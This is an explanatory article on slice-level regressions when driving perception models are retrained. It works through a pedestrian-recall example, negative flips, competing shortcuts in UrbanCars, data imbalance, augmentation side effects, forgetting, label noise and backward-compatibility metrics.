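# Slice-level regressions when perception models are retrained to fix known weaknesses

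## What is a slice-level regression, and why can average accuracy hide it?

A slice-level regression occurs when a new version of a machine-learning model performs worse than the old one on one describable group of inputs, such as pedestrians at night. It counts as a regression even if the model's average performance rises, which it may well do. Much of the controlled evidence comes from image classification, where experiments are cheap. The stakes are higher in automated driving, where the affected inputs can represent a small group of people.

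### Perception models and retraining

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In an automated vehicle, the data come from cameras, and often also from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The description is largely a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, a van ahead and a cyclist beside the van. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar input over time into objects and other features. Later components use these to predict what other road users will do and to plan the vehicle's path. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path without accounting for that person.

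Most modern perception models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Developers supply images with the pedestrians already marked, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's output closer to the marks. Retraining repeats this process, usually on a changed set of images. It can start afresh or from the existing weights, and engineers call the latter fine-tuning.

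Teams often retrain a model because they have a larger and more varied dataset that should raise overall accuracy, as *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes. A narrower reason is that someone has found a weak slice. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property. For pedestrian perception, *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) defines slices for low light, people close to or behind vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and dense crowds.

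Differences between slices can be large. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors and found that hiding any body joint raised the miss rate, but the average gap between hidden and visible joints was 21.1% for hips, knees and ankles against 4.7% for eyes, ears and nose. Parked cars hide the lower-body joints, where the gap is larger. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found weak slices related to occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour in two road-scene models, and to age in a third model trained on railway scenes.

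The obvious response to a weak slice is to collect more examples of it and retrain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such a loop. Automated systems and rider feedback flag behaviour that needs work. The company then extracts and labels the relevant data, retrains its models, and checks the result in simulation and then against its safety framework. The loop runs continually, and each new version could be worse than the last at something.

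The incumbent is the model now in service, and the candidate is the retrained model that developers propose as its replacement.

In software engineering, a regression is lost performance, where something that worked before a change does not work after it. This is unrelated to regression analysis, the statistical fitting of curves to data. For example, Tesla held back version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta software in October 2021 because, as Elon Musk explained, internal testers had found "Regression in some left turns at traffic lights" (Insurance Journal, 2021). That software does much more than perception, and the article gives no cause, so the episode cannot be counted as a perception failure. But it resembles a slice-level regression in that the release included several improvements and the loss was confined to one kind of situation.

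### A worked example

In this invented example, developers retrain a detector because it missed too many pedestrians at night. They test the incumbent and the retrained candidate on the same 10,000 pedestrians and measure recall, the share of those pedestrians that each detector finds. Recall doesn't count false alarms, which have to be measured separately. For simplicity, each pedestrian belongs to exactly one row.

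| Slice | Pedestrians | Incumbent finds | Candidate finds | Recall, old to new | Effect on total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 8,000 | 7,680 | 7,720 | 96.0% to 96.5% | +0.40 points |
| Night | 1,200 | 960 | 1,080 | 80.0% to 90.0% | +1.20 points |
| Rain | 600 | 510 | 516 | 85.0% to 86.0% | +0.06 points |
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 180 | 160 | 90.0% to 80.0% | −0.20 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,330 | 9,476 | 93.30% to 94.76% | +1.46 points |

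The repair worked, raising recall at night by ten points and total recall by almost one and a half points. But recall for wheelchair users fell by ten points, and the candidate misses 40 of them, compared with 20 for the incumbent.

Total recall is a weighted average of the slice recalls, and each slice's weight is its share of the test set: 0.80 for daytime, 0.12 for night, 0.06 for rain and 0.02 for wheelchair users. The change in the total is the sum of each slice's change times its weight:

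0.80 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 1.46 points

A slice with a weight of 0.02 can move total recall by at most two percentage points, even if recall on the slice drops from 100% to zero. In this example, the candidate could find only 15 of the 200 wheelchair users, a recall of 7.5%, and total recall would still rise from 93.30% to 93.31%.

Weighting every slice equally does not reveal the loss here. The plain mean of the four slice recalls also rises, from 87.75% to about 88.13%, because the gain at night cancels the loss among wheelchair users and the other two slices improve slightly. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) note in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that an average can rise while performance on any one of its slices falls. Changing the weights only changes which losses are easy to overlook, so ruling out a loss on a slice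 requires checking that slice directly.

That assumes the test data labels the slice, which is often doubtful. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that people who use mobility aids are a small and more vulnerable group of road users, and that widely used driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not separate them from other pedestrians. Suppose the invented test set had no wheelchair label either, and all 200 wheelchair users appeared in daytime images. The daytime row would then rise from 7,860 to 7,880 correct out of 8,200, or from 95.9% to 96.1%. A table broken down by slice would show an improvement in every row.

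Rare conditions can also be missing from a test sample entirely. Hüger sampled 1,000 driving frames from a public dataset, and an automatic brightness check tagged two of them (0.2%) as night. A random selection of 200 frames for closer testing contained neither, so it could not have revealed a regression at night.

In image classification, researchers have measured average accuracy rising while accuracy on some categories fell. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Training on random crops of each picture, a form of data augmentation, raises average accuracy, but earlier work had found that strong augmentation reduced accuracy on some categories by as much as 20%.

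Part of that loss was an artefact of scoring, because many ImageNet photographs have more than one defensible label and the original scoring accepts only one. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every plausible label, the average loss in the 50 worst-hit categories fell from 5% to 1%, and no category lost more than 11%. The experiment compares training recipes rather than successive releases of a product, but average accuracy can hide losses in the same way in both cases. The result is also a reason to check a slice's labels before concluding that a candidate model performs worse on it.

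### Three cases that look alike

Accuracy on a slice is also an average, so it can hide losses too. Finding them requires comparing the two versions input by input. A negative flip is an input that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows that average accuracy can stay the same while predictions on individual images change. The paper compares two ImageNet classifiers of identical design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly between gains and losses, replacing one network with the other would leave accuracy unchanged, but 5.2% of images would go from correctly to incorrectly classified (negative flips).

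When people say an update broke something, they may mean any of three things, and each takes different evidence to find.

In the simplest kind of slice-level regression, retraining improves one slice but makes another worse. For example, a model retrained to improve detection at night may get worse at detecting wheelchair users. Comparing the current and retrained models on each slice will reveal this, provided someone has defined the affected slice and gathered enough examples of it.

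A failure that was fixed can also return. Suppose an early version of the invented detector missed people crouching beside parked cars, a later version fixed this, and the present candidate misses them again. A sudden loss looks like any other regression from the incumbent, but the loss can also be gradual. If developers accept a drop of up to two points on any slice, and recall on crouching people drops by two points in each of five releases, every release passes its comparison with the previous version even though recall falls by ten points in total. To catch this, developers need to compare the candidate with a record of past failures and how well each fix once worked, as well as with the latest incumbent.

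The target slice can also improve on net while some of its members get worse. In the table, the candidate finds 120 more night pedestrians than the incumbent. That figure is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, and the totals do not determine either number. The incumbent missed 240 people at night. The candidate could find 120 of those and lose nobody, or find all 240 and lose 120 others whom the incumbent found. In both cases it finds 1,080 of 1,200. If the 120 lost pedestrians have something in common, such as dark clothing, they form a smaller slice that has regressed inside the slice the developers set out to repair.

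*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds its evaluation around this distinction. In its account, a release decision depends on whether the update beats the version in service and on which scenarios that version passed and the update fails. The paper tests driving planners, which choose the vehicle's path from a list of objects, rather than perception models. One planner in service passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios. After one kind of update, it passed three that it had failed before and failed one that it had passed, which raised the total to 50. Numbers this small prove little about the update method, but the total alone would not have shown the lost scenario, which was found by counting losses and gains separately.

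In a safety-critical product, a slice-level regression can also make the safety case inaccurate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and test results are evidence about the version that developers tested. If the safety case for the invented detector cites 90% recall for wheelchair users, that claim is false for the candidate, even if the total has improved. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company analyzes safety-relevant software updates the same way it originally judged whether its system was ready.

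### Why this differs from an ordinary software bug

Conventional software regresses too, and engineers have long had terms for the problem. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (2019), from an international body that certifies software testers, distinguishes confirmation testing from regression testing. Confirmation testing checks that a repaired failure does not recur, while regression testing looks for defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in unchanged areas of the software. In the invented example, the night row is the confirmation test and the other rows are regression tests.

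The phrase "unchanged areas" fits a program better than a neural network. The ISTQB glossary also defines modularity, the degree to which a system consists of separate components such that a change to one has minimal impact on the others, and analyzability, which includes the degree to which one can assess the impact of an intended change. Programs vary widely in both, but an engineer who edits a function can usually list the places that call it, read them, and judge reasonably well what the edit might affect. The list may be incomplete, which is why regression tests exist.

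A neural network has no such list, because it uses the same weights for every input. A training step that improves the output on a night image changes weights that the network also uses for an image of a wheelchair user at noon, and no label shows which weights matter for night and which for wheelchairs. Unless developers freeze part of the network, retraining leaves no area unchanged.

Automated driving is moving towards fewer, larger models. In its account of ten lessons, Waymo says the industry once relied on specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. The company now prefers larger models because, it says, separate modules become unmaintainable at scale and large models make better use of data. Those are serious advantages, but a repair to pedestrian detection can now presumably disturb functions that used to sit in a different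 model.

A model can regress even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. Rebuilding a conventional program from the same source code should not change its behavior, but retraining a model on the same data can. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk classifier twice on identical data with different random seeds, and repeated the experiment 25 times. The first and second models were equally accurate on average, at 70.5%, but the second misclassified about 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. No edit caused these errors, so reviewing edits could not have predicted them. To find them, an engineer has to run both models on the same inputs and compare the answers.

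## Why does repairing one slice damage another?

Since all slices share the same weights, retraining a network on one slice can help or harm the others, depending on the direction in which the weights move. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient of the loss on slice A, written ∇L_A, lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. To improve slice A, the training algorithm subtracts a small multiple η of this gradient from the weights. The loss on another slice, B, then changes by roughly

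−η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the sum is positive, the loss on B falls too and the repair helps both slices. If it is negative, the loss on B rises. A single retraining run can do both, as in the invented detector, where the night repair helped the daytime slice and harmed wheelchair users.

Experiments, mostly on image classifiers, suggest several reasons why two slices would pull the weights in opposite directions, which the formula does not explain. The experiments are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how large its effect would be in a driving detector.

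### Competing shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as the background behind an object. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when developers try to remove one of several shortcuts in a dataset. The title refers to the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The UrbanCars dataset was built to control the shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto a photograph of a place, with a second object to its right. The classifier must label the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.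 Background and object vary independently within each car type, so both match the car in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images. Only the background doesn't match in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object type.

Researchers usually score such datasets by accuracy on the worst group. In UrbanCars, both cues tend to mislead in that group, so the score may not show when a model relies less on one cue but more on the other. Li and colleagues instead measure three gaps. Each is the accuracy a model would have on the training mix of groups minus its accuracy on images where only the background is unusual, only the co-occurring object is unusual, or both are.

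After standard training, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 97.6% accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy dropped by 15.3 points when only the background cue was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object cue was. When both were misleading, it dropped by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Li and colleagues then tried methods meant to remove shortcuts, including group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Standard training minimises the average loss, so a group with 0.25% of the images has little effect. Group DRO tracks the loss on each group and gives more weight to the groups where it is highest. It can only do this for groups that someone has labelled. With background labels alone, it uses four groups, one for each pairing of car type and background, regardless of the object.

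The table gives results for group DRO, subsampling and domain-independent training. Subsampling discards images until all labelled groups are the same size. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier on shared features for each combination of cues.

| Method | Shortcut labels used in training | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
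| Standard training | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Domain-independent | both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

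With background labels, group DRO cut the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 26.9. Accuracy on images where only the object is misleading fell from 86.4% to 69.1%. With object labels, the background gap widened instead. A developer who had labelled only backgrounds would have seen the target slices improve but would have lacked the object labels needed to detect the loss.

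Some methods try to work without shortcut labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, treats the images it gets wrong as cases where a shortcut fails, and gives those images extra weight when training a second network. On UrbanCars, which gap shrank depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, JTT cut the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. After two passes, it cut the object gap to 5.3 but widened the background gap to 23.3.

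Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which a network learns the background and object cues. After one pass through the training data, a network trained in the standard way gave answers that matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, the background figure had fallen to 71.2% and the object figure had risen to about the same level. Methods that guess shortcut labels from a first network's mistakes therefore depend on when that network's training stops. This explains their failures, but not those of group DRO, which is given the labels.

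Li and colleagues describe the damage as greater reliance on the shortcut that remains. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that doesn't require reliance to increase. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue adds a vote of fixed strength for or against the correct label, and the model is right if the votes sum to more than zero. Suppose the car body has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. Removing the background shortcut sets its vote to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

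| Misleading cue | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 (right) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Background only | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 (right) | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 (right) |
| Both | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 (wrong) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |

Before the repair, the combined evidence from the car body and the background outweighed that from a misleading object. After the repair, the model no longer uses the background, so the object outweighs the car body even though its influence hasn't grown. Alavi proves that in this model, as developers remove more shortcuts, the total evidence for the correct answer always rises in the group where it is lowest, even while some other groups go from right to wrong. The UrbanCars results fit that pattern. Group DRO with labels for one cue lowered accuracy on a group that had been doing well, but raised it from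 28.4% to about 40% when both cues were misleading.

Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Both the scene and the watermark predicted the type of bird. Randomising the backgrounds during training cut accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

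The losses were larger in an experiment that added four artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs. When a shortcut had been counteracting another misleading cue, removing it caused an average loss of 32.7 points. Groups whose misleading cues had all been removed lost 8.5 points, although they were predicted not to change. Alavi attributes this to animals that the network could not recognise from their appearance and had been classifying correctly through the remaining shortcuts.

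Something similar could happen in a pedestrian detector. Suppose the network relies partly on the pavement to detect wheelchair users because their outline is rare in its training data. Adding night images from roads without pavements then makes the pavement a less useful cue. The retrained network may find more people at night but miss wheelchair users it previously detected with the help of the pavement.

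### How far the trade can be avoided

With labels for both cues, all three methods in the table shrank all three gaps, so repairing one shortcut does not have to strengthen the effect of another. However, each gap is measured relative to the model's own accuracy on the training mix, so it also shrinks if that accuracy falls. Subsampling reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 4.7 points, but accuracy on images with only an unusual background fell from 82.3% to 66.4%.

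Domain-independent training did better, improving accuracy on all three kinds of unusual image. But the figures imply that accuracy on ordinary images, where both cues match the car, fell from about 99% to about 89%. If this model replaced the standard one, the drop would be a regression on the most common slice.

Some methods narrow the gaps with little or no loss of accuracy. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, shrank every gap and lost only 0.9 points on the training mix. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and uses no shortcut labels, narrowed all three gaps slightly and raised accuracy to 98.3%.

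UrbanCars is artificial and its shortcuts are very strong, but Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which networks learn to associate with cartons. ImageNet-W, their test set, adds a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. This lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. ResNet-50's accuracy on the carton category rose by 40 points, because the watermark is associated with the correct label there.

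They then retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using methods that each targeted one shortcut, and the side effects were mostly small. Style transfer, which repaints images to make texture less informative, left the watermarks visible or made them stand out more. The amount by which a watermark raised carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category, so the increase amounts to three images. Over all 1,000 categories, the accuracy drop caused by the watermark grew from 25.40 to 25.93 points. Training on watermarked images cut that drop to 5.78 points, while the gap that measures reliance on backgrounds widened from 5.19 to 5.34.

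Li and colleagues count even a 1% wider gap as amplification, so the number of methods that "amplify a shortcut" on ImageNet overstates the problem. Retraining only the last layer may also limit the damage. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images throughout gained 52 points on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 after standard training. But its overall drop was 17.3 points rather than 26.7, so this result is mixed too.

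Later work on UrbanCars confirms that it is hard to remove several shortcuts at once. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing visual bias, found that group DRO and two other methods did poorly on UrbanCars, and attributed this to the methods being designed for a single bias. Domain-independent training was among the methods that generally did better.

In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from a frozen CLIP, a large network trained to match images with captions. The classifier was right on 38.71% of the worst group. PRISM, an existing method that uses a language model to name likely biases and then removes the matching directions from the features, lowered worst-group accuracy to 3.23%. Giving PRISM the two true shortcuts raised it only to 17.74%.

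Mertia and colleagues call this a whac-a-mole failure, but their figures look more like general damage, since PRISM repaired neither shortcut. The worst accuracy among groups with an unusual background fell from 68.55% to 32.30%, and among groups with an unusual object from 65.32% to 33.10%. Their own method, which needs no shortcut labels, pushes apart images of different classes that CLIP places close together. It raised both figures above 83%, and overall accuracy from 81.18% to 90.59%. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that improving one group must harm another, though the starting point was a simple classifier on frozen features.

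Studies disagree about whether a repair carries over to shortcuts that nobody has identified. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on synthetic examples of some misleading cues. This helped the models with cues they had not seen, but somewhat reduced their overall performance. Alavi got the opposite result with eight artificial shortcuts on the cat and dog pictures. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead. Developers who fix known shortcuts therefore cannot assume that unknown ones have become less harmful.

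### Changed data balance and shifted thresholds

Adding examples of a weak slice also changes the proportions of everything else in the training set. The subsampling results show how much this can matter, because subsampling changes only which images the network is trained on. With background labels, the smallest of the four groups holds 2.5% of the images, so making all four equal in size keeps 10% of the data. In that subset, the background no longer predicts the car type, but the object still matches the car type 95% of the time. The network also has far fewer images to learn the cars' appearance from.

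Balancing on the background more than tripled the object gap, to 36.4 points, and balancing on the object almost quadrupled the background gap. Balancing on both cues leaves only about 1% of the images, which is probably why accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%.

A driving team would be more likely to add night images than to delete daytime ones, but adding images also changes the proportions. If the new images double the size of the training set and none of them shows a wheelchair user, the share of images that show one halves.

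The training mix also affects how readily a classifier predicts each class. In Alavi's linear model, training adds log(π / (1 − π)) to the score for a class that makes up a share π of the training data. This term is lower for rarer classes, so predicting them takes more evidence.

This matters for a detector because it reports an object only when its score passes a threshold. Suppose pedestrians made up 20% of the image regions in the incumbent's training data, but only 10% in the candidate's, because the new night footage is mostly empty road. The added term falls by 0.81, from log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 to log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. If nothing else changes, a pedestrian with a probability of 0.95 under the incumbent gets 0.89 under the candidate. One with 0.60 gets 0.40 and drops below a threshold of 0.5. Slices whose members were already close to the threshold, such as small, distant or half-hidden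 people, lose the most detections. Lowering the threshold would recover them but would also cause more false alarms.

Real detectors are more complicated than this, but Alavi saw the effect in a deep network. In part of the bird experiment, some training images showed the wrong bird for their label, to imitate a faulty editing tool. Alavi predicted how many of these errors the network would tolerate, assuming that the two classes were equally common. But one class made up only 21% of the data, and the predicted limits were too high. After the predictions failed, Alavi corrected for the imbalance and got limits of 3% when training removed only the background shortcut and 21% when it removed both, which matched the points where accuracy broke down. With both shortcuts removed and errors in 20% or more of the images, the network simply predicted the more common class.

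### Augmentation that helps some classes and harms others

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, often to make it less sensitive to framing, lighting or occlusion. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun measured the effect of augmentation on each ImageNet category. They trained ResNet-50 with random crops and varied the minimum crop size from the whole picture down to 8% of it. Average accuracy rose as they allowed smaller crops, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, so an unlucky run cannot explain the falls.

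They also tested whether cropping had improved accuracy in each category. For ResNet-50, they could reject an improvement at the 95% confidence level in 4.5% of the 1,000 categories. Chance alone could produce about that many rejections if cropping made no difference to any category. At the 99% level, they could still reject an improvement in 2.6% of categories, well above the 1% that chance could produce. The share at the 95% level was lower for two other networks, at 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that doesn't alter images, also helped some categories and harmed others.

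The damage can appear in a task that the augmented training never covered. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops. A perception team that builds on a pretrained network could likewise lose accuracy because someone else changed how that network was trained.

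Barn spiders turned out to be a poor example, because the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy on them under the more lenient labels that Kirichenko and colleagues used. They attribute the losses that remained to overlap between categories. A tight crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". After training on enough of these crops, the network classifies a photograph of a wheel as "car".

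Among the most affected categories, about 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, 16% involved near-synonyms such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% involved unrelated objects such as a bath towel and a pillow. Categories with fewer training images may be more vulnerable, as 21% of the 104 such categories in ImageNet were among the most affected.

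Leaving the wheel images uncropped doesn't help, because the harm to "wheel" comes from the crops of cars. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off augmentation for the categories it harmed. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, average accuracy on the 50 worst-hit categories fell from 53.93% to 43.02%. They then softened the cropping for 50 of the categories that the network had begun to predict more often for images from other categories. Accuracy on the worst-hit categories rose to 56.34%, while the overall average fell only slightly, from 76.79% to 76.68%.

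*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that limits how much augmentation widens accuracy gaps between classes. For someone investigating a regression, the car and wheel case suggests checking both the slice that got worse and whatever the model now mistakes it for.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

If developers fine-tune a detector only on night images, the loss includes no daytime errors, so nothing counteracts a training step that makes daytime detection worse. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. Training on the old and new data together puts daytime errors back into the loss, but the detector can still get worse on individual examples.

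Srivastava and colleagues counted forgetting events in their credit-risk classifier. A forgetting event occurs when the model has classified an example correctly and then gets it wrong after a later pass through the data. They trained two models on the same data and grouped the examples by which models ended up right. During the first model's training, examples that both models got right averaged 0.51 forgetting events, and those that both got wrong averaged 0.83. Negative flips, which the first model got right and the second got wrong, averaged 1.52. Deep networks showed the same pattern.

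Negative flips are therefore concentrated among examples that a model already tends to forget. The experiment did not add a new slice, so it did not measure how much a model would forget when fine-tuned on one. But it suggests that a slice developers have just repaired is at particular risk in the next round of training.

Leaving out the old data seems riskier than reusing the old weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that when the new training set contained all the old data, starting from the old model's weights consistently improved accuracy and preserved more of the old model's correct predictions.

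### Label noise in the new data

A model can also learn errors from new data. The first dataset for a product may be small and carefully checked, while later additions are larger and cheaper. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this by training an incumbent model on a small clean dataset and a candidate on the same data plus examples with deliberate errors.

In one experiment, the training set for a model that recognises 62 letters and digits grew from 4,960 images to 24,800. Label errors swapped "i" with "l" and "o" with "0" at a rate of 25%. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case "l" from 77% to 17%. Accuracy on the capital "Z" also fell, from 79% to 21%, although its labels were not swapped.

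Damage also spread in a test with handwritten digits, where images of 0 labelled as 6 were added to the training set. Negative flips became more common for 2, 5 and 9 as well as for 6. Checking only the categories with suspect labels would have missed the increase for 2, 5 and 9.

Retraining can damage a slice that cuts across the model's own categories, and a breakdown by category can miss the damage. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and flipped labels only on reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they flipped between 40% and 47% of these labels, the candidate was more accurate than the incumbent on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips (reviews the incumbent got right and the candidate got wrong), compared with 20% when the labels were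 clean.

Occlusion did less harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers covered about a fifth of the picture in some of the car images. The candidate kept most of the incumbent's correct answers until more than 80% of the car images were covered this way. Mild occlusion can even help, which is why developers use it as augmentation. Consistently wrong labels are more dangerous, because the network can learn them as a rule. A driving team would face this risk if it labelled new night footage with an automatic tool that tends to miss people in dark clothing, because the new images would train the detector to miss those people too.

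### Randomness in training

A new random seed can cause losses even when the training data is unchanged, as the retrained credit-risk classifier showed, because it changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Srivastava and colleagues used this kind of retraining as the baseline for their other experiments. They measured backward trust compatibility (BTC), the share of the incumbent's correct answers that the candidate keeps. BTC averaged 94.5% for the credit-risk classifier, which works out to about 77 negative flips among the 1,973 test cases.

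The classifier was a logistic regression, whose loss has essentially one lowest point. Two runs should therefore agree if training continues for long enough, so the differences presumably arose because training stopped earlier. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different runs can settle in different ones. This helps explain why the two identically designed ImageNet networks that Yan and colleagues compared disagreed so often.

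Regressions are concentrated in a subset of cases. Srivastava and colleagues compared many pairs of models and collected every case that flipped from right to wrong in at least one pair. The collection grew quickly over the first five pairs, then levelled off at about 800 cases, or 40.5% of the test set. The models were unsure about most of these cases, although one model or the other had answered some of them confidently. Retraining for any purpose can therefore introduce errors in a slice made up largely of borderline cases.

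After a single training run, it is hard to tell whether a particular repair caused a loss on a small slice. A fairer comparison also includes several retraining runs of the current model on its original data, with new seeds, to measure how much performance on the slice varies when nothing else has changed.

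## How is the change between two model versions measured?

When engineers run the incumbent and the candidate on the same labelled inputs, each input has one of four outcomes. Suppose the counts for the 10,000 pedestrians in the invented example are as follows.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,130 (both right) | 200 (negative flips) | 9,330 |
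| Incumbent wrong | 346 (positive flips) | 324 (both wrong) | 670 |
| Total | 9,476 | 524 | 10,000 |

Several measures are calculated from these four cells. RR is the number of inputs both versions get right, RW is the number of negative flips, WR is the number of positive flips, WW is the number both get wrong, and N is the total number of inputs.

| Measure | Formula | All pedestrians | Wheelchair users |
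|---|---|---|---|
| Positive flip rate | WR / N | 346 / 10,000 = 3.46% | 8 / 200 = 4% |
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | RW / N | 200 / 10,000 = 2.0% | 28 / 200 = 14% |
| Backward trust compatibility (BTC) | RR / (RR + RW) | 9,130 / 9,330 = 97.9% | 152 / 180 = 84.4% |
| Backward error compatibility (BEC) | WW / (RW + WW) | 324 / 524 = 61.8% | 12 / 40 = 30% |
| Prediction churn | changed outputs / N | 546 / 10,000 = 5.5% | 36 / 200 = 18% |

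NFR comes from Yan and colleagues. BTC goes back to *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a study of people making decisions with a model's advice. The study found that a more accurate update can make the team perform worse by conflicting with what the person has learned about when to trust the model. Srivastava and colleagues added BEC, the share of the candidate's errors that the incumbent also made.

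### Why the accuracy gain is not enough

The incumbent is right on the RR and RW inputs, and the candidate is right on the RR and WR inputs. RR counts toward both, so the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate (the share of inputs in WR) minus the negative flip rate (the share in RW). Here the change is 3.46 − 2.00 = 1.46 points overall and 4 − 14 = −10 points for wheelchair users.

As with the night pedestrians, the same gain can come from few flips or many. An update from 90% to 91% accuracy can change as few as 1% of predictions or as many as 19%, according to *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the upper limit is the sum of the two models' error rates.

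When Yan and colleagues replaced a small ImageNet classifier, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 4.39 points. But a slightly larger share of the images, 4.89%, were negative flips, which the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. The positive flip rate must therefore have been 9.28%.

Researchers often measure forgetting by the fall in accuracy on earlier data, which is also a net figure. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with identical forgetting, although one newly misclassifies one example in ten and the other three in ten.

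### How each measure can mislead

NFR divides by all inputs, including those the incumbent got wrong, which cannot become negative flips. If an incumbent finds only 20% of the people in a hard slice and the candidate loses every one of them, NFR is 20%, while BTC is zero. An overall NFR can also hide losses concentrated in one slice. In the example, wheelchair users are 2% of the pedestrians but 14% of the negative flips.

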